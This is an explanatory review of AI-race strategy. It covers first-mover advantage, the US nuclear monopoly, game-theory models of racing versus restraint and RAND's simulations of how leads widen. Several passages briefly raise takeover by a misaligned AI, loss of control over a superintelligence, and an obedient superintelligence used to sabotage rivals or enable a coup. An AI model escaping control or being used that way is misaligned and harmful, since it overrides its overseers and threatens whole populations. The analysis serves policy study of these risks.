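Economists and management researchers have asked for decades whether the first company in a market keeps its advantage. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) summarises the main reasons it might, citing a 1988 paper by Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery. A company that patents its invention or keeps it secret can go on selling a better product. Customers may find it expensive to switch to a competitor. The company can also acquire scarce resources before anyone else wants them, which in AI could mean chips, data or researchers.

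Later entrants benefit from the pioneer's research without paying for it, know more about what customers want and what regulators will allow, and may be freer to change direction. Askell and her two co-authors, who all worked at OpenAI at the time, cite research arguing that these advantages often outweigh those of being first. They therefore acknowledge that the assumption of a first-mover advantage in AI "may not be true". Their paper examines how competition could make companies neglect safety if the first-mover advantage is at least moderate. People who cite it as evidence that companies must race overlook this condition.

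So far, AI companies have had a weak hold on their customers. Asia Society's *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* reports that in 2025 the most popular model among users of the coding tool Cursor changed nearly every month. Arbel and Tokson see few network effects, which arise when a product becomes more useful to each customer as others join. They also quote an internal memo in which a Google engineer wrote that neither Google nor OpenAI had a "moat". Scarce resources are a better reason to expect a lasting advantage, because a company that has reserved most of the available chips can keep them from its rivals even if its customers aren't loyal.

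The lead may never change hands, even in a race without a finishing line. Askell and colleagues mention a 2010 study by Breitmoser and co-authors, who noted that perpetual research races tend to become monopolies held by the leader. Such results may not apply well to countries. A company that falls too far behind can run out of money or leave the market, but a government that considers AI essential to its survival can fund a losing programme for decades.

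### Using AI more widely than the rival

*Most Technologies Aren't Races*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, compares the AI race to a race for electricity. Thomas Edison became rich, but the balance of power stayed the same and every developed country now has electricity. The post limits this comparison to the case in which AI turns out to be a normal transformative technology.

On that assumption, how widely a country uses AI may matter more than whether it built the best model. Suppose the best model makes workers 30 percent more productive and a slightly worse one 25 percent. A country that uses the best model in a tenth of its work gains 3 percent, while one that uses the worse model in half of its work gains 12.5 percent. Price and ease of use can therefore make up for a difference in quality, and Asia Society reports that recent Chinese models cost about a tenth as much to use as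 leading American ones.

In *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, Kahl and Mitre think the United States has a narrow lead in the pursuit of AGI but is in a more precarious position elsewhere. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run around the clock without workers. Its government can move commercial technology into the armed forces quickly, while slow procurement holds up the Pentagon. America could therefore reach the frontier first and still lose the wider contest. Wang adds that China had a third of America's electricity generating capacity in 2000 and more than two and a half times as much as America in 2024.

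China's strengths in manufacturing and electricity would matter less if the best AI could do things that a slightly worse one couldn't do at all. Only one laboratory would need to use an AI that automated AI research, and the country with more robots in its factories might find that the other country had designed much better ones. The importance of broad use is a good reason to doubt that today's lead in models decides very much. But it is a weaker reply to people who expect an intelligence explosion, because they don't think the leader would have to wait for its economy to adopt the technology.

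### Disabling a rival permanently

If rivals can always copy, steal or rediscover what the leader knows, the leader can make its victory last only by stopping them from using it. This is why Arbel and Tokson's list of lasting victories contains only conquest, destruction and threats. Even then, surviving researchers could rebuild a destroyed laboratory unless the leader kept watching, and a threat works only while it is credible.

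The rival could also act first, because falling behind in research would not stop it from using the weapons it already had. A government that saw a superweapon coming might decide that attacking immediately, perhaps with nuclear weapons, offered better odds than waiting. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect governments in this position to consider sabotage and physical attacks.

One reply is that superintelligence could make it easy to disable a rival. It might sabotage data centres without killing anyone and then monitor a whole country with little effort, which would be closer to routine policing than to an unthinkable war. Arbel and Tokson accept that the strategic advantages of superintelligence are "potentially enormous". They answer that many of China's nuclear systems are not connected to networks, and that it would be reckless to deploy a superintelligence before anyone knew how to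 reliably align it with human goals. That recklessness is a reason not to try, but it doesn't show that the attempt would fail. A superintelligence could also use methods other than hacking. Aschenbrenner's scenario relies on submarine detection, tiny drones and missile interceptors.

The leader would still need extraordinary confidence that its attack would work. If a rival had 300 warheads able to reach the leader's cities and the attack disabled 99 percent of them, three would remain. The leader could not rehearse the attack under realistic conditions and would have to trust that its AI had found every weapon. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that an AI that could overwhelm a country that has today's technology might not overwhelm one whose own AI was only slightly behind.

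Arbel and Tokson therefore have good reason to say that politicians who promise a lasting military victory are promising an attack or the threat of one. They have not shown that the harm to the attacker would always outweigh the gain. That depends on whether a large gap could open before the rival caught up or struck first. Their case against such a gap relies on diffusion, which a secretive leader would try to stop.

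### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those roughly four years, only the United States had the bomb, and it didn't use it to prevent other countries from getting one.

The Soviet bomb programme caught up in several of the ways that AI developers do now. Hiroshima proved that a bomb would work. An official American history of the project, published within days of the bombing, described which approaches had succeeded. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the Los Alamos laboratory, passed on details of the plutonium bomb, and the first Soviet device closely followed that design. But the Soviet Union still had to find uranium, reactors and thousands of skilled workers for itself, because spying could not supply them.

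The United States did not use its atomic monopoly for several reasons. It had only about a dozen bombs in 1947 and around 50 in 1948. A 1949 military study concluded that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would not by itself force a surrender, and that the Soviet army could still advance rapidly into Western Europe. American intelligence also knew too little about Soviet facilities to be sure of destroying them.

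Officials also believed they had more time. In 1949 American intelligence still put the most likely date of a Soviet bomb in mid-1953. A few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy. The American government proposed such control in 1946, but the Soviet Union refused, and Truman did not start a preventive war against a recent ally. The monopoly did not make the Soviet Union obey in smaller matters either. Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, when he had no bomb.

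Roggeveen, in his Lowy Institute article, adds that the value of being first depended on the conflict. In the Second World War it mattered greatly who got the bomb first, because countries were already fighting for survival and would use it at once. In the Cold War it is less clear that being second, or even third or fourth, made much difference. He thinks judging the AI race requires asking the same kind of questions: whether AI would be a greater weapon than the bomb, and whether the struggle between America and China is like the Second World War or the Cold War.

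Some differences between AI and the atomic bomb favor the leader, and others favor its rivals. AI may speed up its own improvement, which the bomb could not do, so four years could be worth far more to an AI leader than they were to Truman. A superintelligence might also find the facilities that American intelligence couldn't. But a rival can steal and copy software without building a uranium industry. And China already has nuclear weapons with which to answer an attack, which the Soviet Union lacked until 1949.

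The mistaken forecast is the part of this history that applies least well to AI. Truman's officials could put off a decision partly because they thought the Soviet bomb was years away. A leader that believed its rival was six weeks from catching up would think it had much less time to decide, even if it was wrong.

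## The case that rational rivals would not race

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a rational government would not race to build superintelligence, even if it believed that the first country to build it would stay ahead for good. The paper accepts two premises from people who want the United States to race: superintelligence would give its first builder a decisive military advantage, and states are rational, well informed and mainly concerned with their own survival. It then argues that anyone who believes both should expect the race to be disastrous even for the winner. The title refers to proposals for an AI version of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. A commission that advises Congress on China recommended such a project in 2024.

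### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

Katzke and Futerman's first concern is war. Nuclear powers avoid attacking each other because the victim could retaliate. A superintelligence that gave its owner a decisive advantage would have to remove that ability, so China and Russia would have good reason to see an American project as a threat to their existence. If they are as rational as the argument for racing assumes, they would consider stopping the project while they still could. Katzke and Futerman expect that a rival might try a limited attack on data centres and chip factories, using cyber, conventional or even small nuclear weapons, in the hope that the United States would not respond with all-out nuclear war.

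If rivals can steal the project's research, they can keep pace and have less reason to attack, but the race is then less worth winning because the United States doesn't get its lead. If security is good enough to prevent theft, an attack may be their only option. Tight security would probably also concentrate the work in a few places, making the project easier to destroy.

Katzke and Futerman see only three ways to race without a serious risk of war. China might not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then there would be no race. The United States might hide its progress, but it would struggle to conceal the electricity use, the construction and the movements of researchers. Or China might be confident enough of winning that it preferred not to attack, but that requires a race so close that neither side could spare time for safety. Aschenbrenner wanted a comfortable American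 lead partly so that the United States could use some of it to work on safety. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a comfortable lead is also the situation most likely to provoke an attack.

Their second concern is losing control of the AI. They take no position on how likely this is, but argue that it would be both worse and more likely if the AI were powerful enough to give a decisive advantage. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's. It would also have to improve extremely fast to overpower every rival's AI and army, because slow progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. Fast improvement leaves little time to develop new methods of control, and methods that work on one system may fail on a much stronger one.

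Even an obedient superintelligence could end the democracy that its builders wanted to defend. The company or officials in charge of it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens as over China, which would make a coup much easier. A race would allow little oversight, because the project would have to be quick and secret. This danger should worry voters more than rulers, though, because a president who expected to control the system might see the concentration of power as a benefit of winning.

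Racing can be rational despite these dangers. In one of the paper's examples, the United States is about to build superintelligence and puts the chance of losing control at 10 percent. It sees a 20 percent chance that China will go ahead if the United States stops, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds. It would stop only if it put the chance of China going ahead below 10 percent.

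Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a stag hunt, which they call a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race, while a side that races alone gets 2 and leaves its rival with 0. With these payoffs, a side does better by holding back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. The chance had to be above one half in the stag hunt near the start of this reference, only because joint restraint was worth 3 there instead of 10. Katzke and Futerman give reasons for a high number but no way to calculate it.

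### Whether the follower would attack

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, agree that a race could lead to war but are less sure that anyone would start a war deliberately. Officials who have never seen a superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction. Cyberattacks might not do enough damage, and it is hard to imagine China or the United States attacking a nuclear power to stop what looks like harmless research. A government that could see its rival's AI going through an intelligence explosion might still take the risk, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. But officials who think superintelligence is too fanciful to fight over are also unlikely to try hard to control it.

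Part of the case against racing is that it could cause a war that nobody planned. AI is harder to count than missiles, so both sides might believe they would win. Faster weapons would leave less time to think in a crisis, and a state falling behind might hand over nuclear launch decisions to AI. A large share of the world's advanced chips come from Taiwan, so a race would make a dispute over the island more dangerous.

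In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of commissioned papers, Sarah Kreps argues that accelerating AGI development could improve strategic stability.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) propose preventing a race through "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", modelled on nuclear deterrence, in which rivals sabotage any state's attempt to dominate through AI. A government that expected sabotage would gain nothing by trying. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum object that the threat deters only governments that already believe in it. It also does little to stop algorithms and chips from improving, so it would delay superintelligence without preventing it. If AI projects learned to defend themselves against cyberattacks, missiles would be the only threat left, and a government might fire them at the wrong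 data centre. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, proposes relying on mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war.

### Risks that remain when the AI obeys

Alignment, which means getting an AI to do what its developers intend, would by itself prevent only one of the five kinds of catastrophe listed in *Against racing to AGI*, a takeover by a misaligned AI. People who favour racing often reply that the leader can make its AI safe by aligning it, but that would leave the other four: misuse of an aligned AI by a person or group seeking to rule the world, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that together cause society to collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems because everybody who refuses to rely on them falls behind. If each of the five had a 3 percent chance and they were independent, the chance of at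 least one would be 1 − 0.97⁵, or about 14 percent.

Several of these dangers require laws, treaties and new institutions, which take time to set up however good the AI is. Racing would also make technical safety research less useful. Much of that research is meant to determine whether a system is dangerous, and the answer matters only if the developer can stop. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of AI before the next one replaces it.

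Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present their whole argument as a series of changes to a prisoner's dilemma, and they warn that only the order of the payoffs matters, not their size.

| One side's payoff | Racers' view | After adding the risks of a race | After doubting a decisive advantage | After adding the benefits of cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
| It races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
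| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| It holds back alone | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Adding the risks of a race makes the outcome worse when both sides race, but the game remains a prisoner's dilemma because racing alone is still worth 4 and holding back together is still worth 3. The game changes only if the decisive advantage is in doubt and the benefits of cooperation are counted. Someone who is certain that the winner takes everything could therefore accept every warning about a two-sided race and still want to race. Persuading that person would also require lowering the payoff for racing alone, on the grounds that a lone racer could cause a catastrophe too.

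### The probability at which the game changes

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, does this. It assumes that the first superintelligence decides everything, so a catastrophe is possible whether one side races or both do. Let W be the gain from winning, D the loss from a catastrophe and p the catastrophe probability. The loser loses as much as the winner gains, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning. One side's expected payoffs are then:

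- both hold back: 0
- it races alone: (1 − p)W − pD
- both race: −pD
- it holds back alone: −(1 − p)W − pD

When both race, the even chances of gaining and losing W cancel out, leaving only the expected loss from a catastrophe. If the rival races, racing is always better than holding back, by (1 − p)W. Both sides always prefer joint restraint to a joint race, by pD. The only comparison that can change is between racing alone and joint restraint. Racing alone is better when

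(1 − p)W > pD, which is the same as p < W ÷ (W + D).

The game is a prisoner's dilemma below that probability and a stag hunt above it. If winning has a payoff of 1 and a catastrophe has a payoff of −9, the threshold is 1 ÷ 10, or 10 percent.

| One side's payoff (W = 1, D = 9) | p = 5% | p = 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| It races alone | 0.50 | −1.00 |
| Both race | −0.45 | −1.80 |
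| It holds back alone | −1.40 | −2.60 |

At 5 percent, a side that expects its rival to hold back gains 0.50 by racing. At 20 percent, it loses 1.00 by racing, so it would rather hold back too. In both columns, a side that expects its rival to race does better by racing.

Ash had argued that deterrence could work only if the catastrophe probability was "well north of 50%". That is true if a catastrophe is only as bad as winning is good, but if it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1 percent. The post also points out that Amodei and Elon Musk, who heads xAI, have publicly put the probability at 10 percent or more.

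The threshold doesn't depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, because a side that races alone cannot lose. Ash's fear of losing to a rival therefore can't turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma, but it can make mutual restraint much harder to reach. At p = 20 percent, a side should hold back if it is at least 44 percent sure that its rival will. If it thinks defeat would be as bad as a catastrophe, so that the payoff for losing is −9 instead of −1, it needs to be at least 80 percent sure. Restraint is also hard to reach when the probability of catastrophe is just above the threshold. At 11 percent, with the original payoffs, a side must be 90 percent sure that its rival will hold back.

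The result also depends on setting the value of joint restraint at zero. A country that expected to get most of AI's benefits safely by waiting would give it a higher value and hold back at a lower catastrophe probability. One that considered delay harmful would do the opposite. A commenter on the post suggests that the gain from winning might be larger than the loss from a catastrophe, since the winner could use the resources of the universe for its own ends. If the gain were twice the loss, the threshold would rise to 67 percent.

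### When a moratorium is in each side's interest

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, ask the same question about countries when one may be ahead. Two of the seven authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe. In the model, each country either pauses, which removes the danger, or races, which carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if it wins. Roussel and colleagues base this figure on surveys of AI researchers.

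A contest function gives each country's chance of winning. If both make the same choice, the leader's chance is

1 ÷ (1 + e^(−Δ/σ)),

where Δ is the size of its lead, σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence, and e is about 2.718. With no lead, the chance is 50 percent. With a lead of 0.2 and an uncertainty of 0.1, it is 88 percent. Racing against a rival that pauses has the same effect as adding 0.15 to a country's lead. Two equal countries would each have a 50 percent chance if both paused, but either could raise its chance to 82 percent by racing alone.

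A safe win is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. The country that loses safely gets 1 − W, where W now stands for the winner's advantage, between 0 and 1. When W is 1 the winner takes everything, and when it is 0 the loser does just as well. If its rival pauses, a country does better by pausing too when

C ≥ (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15/σ)) × (its chance of losing if both pause) − 1.

A similar condition gives the higher cost at which it would pause even if its rival raced. For two equal countries, the formulas give these results:

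| Winner's advantage | Uncertainty | Both race if C is below | Both pause or both race if C is between | Both pause if C is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.6 and 8.9 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 and 5.9 | 5.9 |

In the first row, a catastrophe has to be nearly nine times as bad as a safe win is good before a country would pause without any assurance about its rival. If it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times as bad, the game is a stag hunt. Pausing is more attractive when the winner's advantage is smaller. It is also more attractive when uncertainty is greater, because extra speed is then less likely to decide the contest.

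When one country is ahead, the follower may race even if the leader pauses. Suppose the leader is 0.2 ahead, uncertainty is 0.1, the winner takes everything and a catastrophe is a loss of 2. The leader pauses even if the follower races, because it will probably win anyway and would rather win safely. The follower has a 12 percent chance of winning if both pause and can raise it to 38 percent by racing. It therefore races, and the leader's restraint strengthens its incentive to do so. Halving the winner's advantage, perhaps through a believable promise to share the benefits, would make the follower pause too.

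"Pause" is a slightly misleading name for the safer choice. When both countries choose it, one of them still builds superintelligence and gets the winner's payoff, so the model describes a careful contest more than a permanent ban. The countries also choose only once, though Roussel and colleagues accept that a real moratorium would require them to choose repeatedly. They expect a pause to remain rational only until a little more safety is worth less than getting ahead, and to be harder to sustain with more countries.

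They also argue that governments now see losing control as more harmful than they used to, citing public warnings, international summits and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. This is weak evidence about C. A government could fund a safety institute because it thought a catastrophe was worth studying, without thinking it bad enough to give up a lead to avoid it.

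### When accelerating is the rational choice

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, start from the assumption that somebody will build AGI. In their model for RAND, two equal countries choose between a normal pace and an accelerated one that neglects safety. The first to build AGI gets A and the second gets B. If either accelerates, both pay a cost c for the added danger. A country that keeps to the normal pace while its rival accelerates has a chance x of finishing first, which is less than one half. Accelerating is the better choice, whatever the rival does, when

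(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c.

The left side is the value of the extra chance of finishing first. Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 0.2. Accelerating alone raises a country's chance from 50 to 80 percent, which is worth 0.3 × 80 = 24. If the shared cost is 10, a country that accelerates alone expects 74 instead of 60, so both accelerate. They then have equal chances again and expect 50 each, 10 less than if neither had accelerated. If the shared cost is 40, a country that accelerates alone expects only 44, so both keeping to the normal pace becomes an equilibrium. Despite the paper's title, the race is a prisoner's dilemma only when the danger is small compared with the advantage of being first.

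Even at the higher cost, it is an equilibrium for both countries to accelerate, under the assumption that a second racer adds no danger. Once one country has accelerated, the damage to both is the same whatever the other does, so the other might as well accelerate to improve its chance of coming first. If a second racer added more than 24 to the cost, the other country would do better to hold back, even though it would probably come second. Abraham and colleagues list the assumption that a second racer adds no danger among those that future work could change.

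In a second version, the countries choose a pace and keep to it over many rounds, with some chance of AGI arriving in each. Until it arrives, they earn returns from ordinary AI. Cooperation is easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if holding back together earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. The second condition looks doubtful for companies that make money by releasing better models than their competitors. In the example above, suppose AGI has a 10 percent chance of arriving each round, and accelerating alone earns 2 more per round than holding back together. The shared cost must then be above 42, rather than 24, for cooperation to be an equilibrium.

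If countries can also react to what their rivals have done, each can threaten to accelerate permanently once the other does. The threat works only if they can detect cheating, and it weakens as AGI gets closer because less time remains to punish a rival that cheats.

Root (2026) is more pessimistic in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, another RAND paper. In his basic model, cooperation between the United States and China produces the most economic growth, but mutual sabotage is the equilibrium. The incentive to compete gets stronger when he adds "wonder weapons" that a breakthrough might make possible, and stronger still when he adds pre-emptive strikes. Repeated interaction also makes things worse in his model, whereas it can support cooperation in the model by Abraham and her colleagues. But when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and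 misalignment, cooperation becomes possible.

In both the models that favour restraint and those that favour racing, a large enough shared danger makes restraint possible, and a large enough prize makes racing rational. (In other models, rational competitors race to a result they all regret.) The two groups differ mostly over how large the danger and the prize are, and whether governments would see them the same way.

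### Whether rivals see the same danger

Abraham and colleagues assume that both countries make the same assessment of the risks. If they don't, the more optimistic country can start a race by itself. In the LessWrong model with W = 1 and D = 9, suppose one side puts the catastrophe probability at 5 percent and the other at 20 percent. The optimist races whatever its rival does. The pessimist knows this and races too, because its expected payoff is −1.80 if it races and −2.60 if it holds back alone. It would have held back if its rival had shared its view of the risk.

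Disagreement of this size is realistic. According to Roussel and colleagues, between 38 and 51 percent of researchers in a large survey gave at least a 10 percent chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. The rest gave a lower figure, so with these payoffs the experts fall on both sides of the threshold. Governments would also have to know each other's estimates. A country that privately feared a catastrophe might race because it believed its rival did not share that fear.

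The rival's intentions are just as uncertain. Rendall and colleagues doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence. They cite the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that people associated with the United States had constructed and promoted almost all of that story. They add that Washington has been inconsistent, loosening export controls on powerful chips while talking of a race. If they are right, an American sprint could cause China to start racing. A central point of *Against racing to AGI* is that a country's decision to race gives its rival evidence that restraint will not work. The paper declines to say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because it takes the view that no government is in that position.

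### Whether anyone could check

In a stag hunt, inspections can miss some violations and still work, as long as each side remains confident enough that the other is holding back. In Katzke and Futerman's example, each side has to put the chance of that above one in nine. In a prisoner's dilemma, that confidence would not be enough, and an agreement would also need penalties large enough to change the payoffs.

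Katzke and Futerman draw on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance may also reveal military secrets. Agreements are easier when inspectors can tell a technology's forbidden uses from its civilian ones, and when the technology isn't spread throughout the economy and armed forces. Katzke and Futerman concede that AI in general meets neither condition. They think a superintelligence project would be different, because it would need enormous data centres that satellites could see. A country could keep the computers that run its military AI somewhere else, so inspectors would learn little about them.

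This was easier to believe of a separate government project than it is of the companies now racing. They train general-purpose models and sell them to the public, so a data centre used to train the next commercial product may look the same from above as one used to train a superintelligence. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that verification would become harder if developers could train a superintelligence across many small sites, or if better algorithms reduced the computing power required. Slow detection and doubts about whether the rival would respond rationally to what it detected would make an agreement harder still.

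Rivals can cooperate in some ways without inspections. Rendall and colleagues point out that no country benefits when a rival loses control of a superintelligence, so each has a reason to share what it learns about alignment. During the Cold War, the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Sharing alignment research would make a race less dangerous even if neither side trusted the other. It might also make racing more attractive, since a lower probability of catastrophe can turn a stag hunt back into a prisoner's dilemma.

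### Whether leaders want what the models assume

The models treat a country as one person who cares about the country's survival. Roussel and colleagues note that real policy comes from many people who are competing with one another. An American president faces an election every four years, and may care more about looking weak next year than about a catastrophe in ten years.

Leaders may also weigh the outcomes differently from their citizens. Hendrycks and colleagues recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and warn that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view during the Second World War, when scientists worried that an atomic explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He said accepting slavery under the Nazis would be better than risking the end of humanity. Both attitudes are rational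 in the narrow sense used in race models.

Leaders' personal interests could favour either racing or holding back. A commenter on *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* suggests that a leader might see superintelligence as a chance to avoid ageing and death. Holding back would then no longer be worth zero to that leader, because it could mean dying before the technology arrived. The author replies that government leaders probably don't consider life extension in these decisions, but that heads of AI companies might.

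### The calls to slow down together

In 2026, many people at AI companies said publicly that they wanted a slower pace. In July more than 1,100 employees signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Amodei called for a slowdown in September. Axios later reported that Musk, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had supported him.

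The companies' public statements don't establish that they are in a stag hunt and need only an assurance about one another. A company in a prisoner's dilemma would also prefer that everybody slowed down, so it would have reason to say the same things. A better test is whether a company accepts rules that would bind it as well as its competitors. Amodei's proposals in November included outside testing and government power to block risky training. Supporting such rules shows that a company prefers joint restraint to a joint race, but it would have that preference in either game. Its support doesn't show that it would hold back without the rules.

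That may be enough for American companies, because Washington could impose the same rules on all of them and punish any that cheated, which would make restraint possible even in a prisoner's dilemma. No authority can do this for the United States and China. Amodei also insists that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, so he would slow down alongside his American competitors only as far as the lead over China allows.

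## Whether a lead grows faster than rivals catch up

How much risk is worth taking to finish first depends partly on what first place would be worth ten or twenty years later. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, by Tobias Sytsma of RAND, models two economies that adopt AGI, one of them slightly ahead, and calculates whether the gap between them closes or widens. People who expect a permanent leader and people who expect any lead to wear away could both represent their views in the model by putting different numbers into the same equations.

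### The gaps and how they change

The model tracks four gaps between a leader and a follower:

- technology (X): how productive a unit of labour is, whether a person or an AI supplies it
- deployment (Z): how much AI labour the economy uses alongside its human workers
- hardware (H): how much capacity the economy has to run AI, including chips, data centres and power
- income (Y): output per person

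Each gap is the natural logarithm of the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are equal, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means a hundred times as much.

If investment responds quickly to higher productivity, Y = X + Z. If it responds slowly, the income gap starts at 70 percent of that sum and approaches the full amount as the leader builds up capital. When hardware is too scarce to run all the AI the leader wants to use, H replaces Z.

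Three equations give the yearly change in the other gaps:

change in X = φ + λx·X + β·min(Z, H)

change in Z = ξ + ρ·X + λz·Z − τ·max(Z − H, 0)

change in H = ψ + μ·Y + λh·H

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent a head start that comes from outside the model, such as from better laboratories or lighter regulation. They widen the gaps for 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then fade.

The most important coefficient is λx, the rate at which a technology gap grows or shrinks in proportion to its size. If λx is negative, diffusion closes the gap. At −0.14, for example, half the gap would disappear in about five years. If λx is positive, the leader is using its better AI to improve its AI faster than the follower can learn from it. The coefficients λz and λh are the equivalent rates for gaps in deployment and hardware. RAND always makes these two negative, because the leader's market eventually saturates and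 the follower can also adopt AI and build data centres.

The remaining coefficients link the gaps to one another. β is the strength of learning by doing, since an economy that uses AI more has more data and experience for improving it. ρ is the effect of better technology on deployment, and μ is how strongly extra income turns into extra hardware. When the leader's deployment gap is larger than its hardware gap, hardware is scarce in the model, and τ is how strongly this pulls deployment back towards what the hardware can support. The technology equation has a "min" because a country learns only from AI that it runs.

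### Three ways for a lead to widen

Once the head start has faded, the outcome depends on feedback. If λx is above zero, the technology gap grows on its own, even without feedback from the other gaps, which is how the model represents an intelligence explosion.

A lead can also widen while knowledge is spreading to the follower. Suppose λx is negative and hardware is plentiful. The deployment gap settles where the push from better technology balances the pull of saturation, so that ρ·X = −λz·Z. Substituting this into the technology equation gives

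change in X = (λx + βρ ÷ (−λz))·X.

The gap widens if the expression in brackets is positive, which happens when

βρ > λx·λz.

The left side is the strength of what RAND calls the development flywheel, a loop in which wider use improves AI and better AI encourages wider use. The right side combines the coefficients for diffusion and saturation, and is positive because both are negative.

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through income. The leader spends its extra income on data centres, which let it run more AI, and the experience improves its technology. Income is now X + H, so the hardware gap settles where μ·(X + H) = −λh·H. The technology gap then widens when

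βμ > λx·(λh + μ).

Scarce hardware slows the leader at first, but it can later make catching up harder for a follower with less income to spend on chips.

With plentiful hardware, slow investment delays the effect on income but doesn't change whether the technology gap widens. The size of the lead doesn't change this either, because every term that remains after the head start is proportional to the gaps. Doubling all the gaps doubles all their changes, so a two-week lead and a two-year lead would both grow or both shrink. Many arguments for racing assume that a lead becomes permanent once it is large enough, but the model can't represent such a threshold.

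### The same lead in different conditions

Suppose the leader starts with gaps of 0.25 in both technology and deployment. If investment responds quickly, the leader's income is e^0.5, or about 1.65, times the follower's. Suppose also that hardware is plentiful and that λx and λz are both −0.2, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it.

If β and ρ are both 0.1, then βρ is 0.01, which is less than λx·λz = 0.04, and each gap shrinks at a rate of 10% per year (−0.2 + 0.1 = −0.1). If β and ρ are both 0.3, then βρ is 0.09, which is more than 0.04, and each gap grows at a rate of 10% per year (−0.2 + 0.3 = 0.1).

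| Years | Leader's income ÷ follower's, β = ρ = 0.1 | Leader's income ÷ follower's, β = ρ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| 10 | 1.20 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.07 | 40 |

Knowledge spreads at the same speed in both columns. The leader becomes 40 times as rich in the last column only because it learns more from using AI and its economy adopts better AI more readily.

That result requires hardware to stay plentiful, which it probably wouldn't. Suppose λh is −0.2 and μ is 0.1, the highest value in RAND's range, which represents investing about 10 percent of GDP in AI infrastructure every year. Even then, the hardware gap would approach only two thirds of the deployment gap, so hardware would become scarce. The lead's growth would then depend on the income loop. The lead would still grow, because βμ = 0.03 exceeds λx·(λh + μ) = 0.02, but it would take about 23 years to double instead of 7. With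 μ at 0.05, the same lead would shrink, eventually halving every 14 years.

### The 4,000 simulations

Nobody has measured most of these coefficients, so RAND drew them at random from wide ranges and ran the model 4,000 times, with the runs divided equally among four lengths of head start and two speeds of investment. It counted a run as extreme if the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years. If both started with equal incomes, the leader's economy would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster to reach that ratio.

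| Head start | Investment | Gap closes | Gap widens but stays below 100-fold | Gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Fast | 20.4% | 33.8% | 45.8% |
| 3 months | Slow | 23.6% | 37.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | Fast | 20.2% | 27.0% | 52.8% |
| 6 months | Slow | 22.2% | 33.0% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | Fast | 20.6% | 22.8% | 56.6% |
| 12 months | Slow | 20.0% | 34.4% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | Fast | 21.6% | 16.4% | 62.0% |
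| 24 months | Slow | 20.2% | 21.4% | 58.4% |

As the equations imply, a longer head start barely affects how many gaps close. It mainly makes the widening gaps larger at the start, so more of them reach the hundredfold mark in time.

Self-improving AI was present in 1,942 of the 2,024 extreme runs. Of the other 82, the hardware loop produced 80 and the development flywheel alone produced two. Extreme runs from the flywheel alone are rare because deployment soon outgrows the hardware, as in the worked example. According to RAND's summary of the study, the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-improving AI and about 14.5 years without it. Some runs with self-improving AI took only three years.

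### Where the percentages come from

RAND drew each coefficient independently and treated every value in its range as equally likely. The table's shares of 39 to 62 percent are therefore not probabilities that an AI race produces an overwhelming winner.

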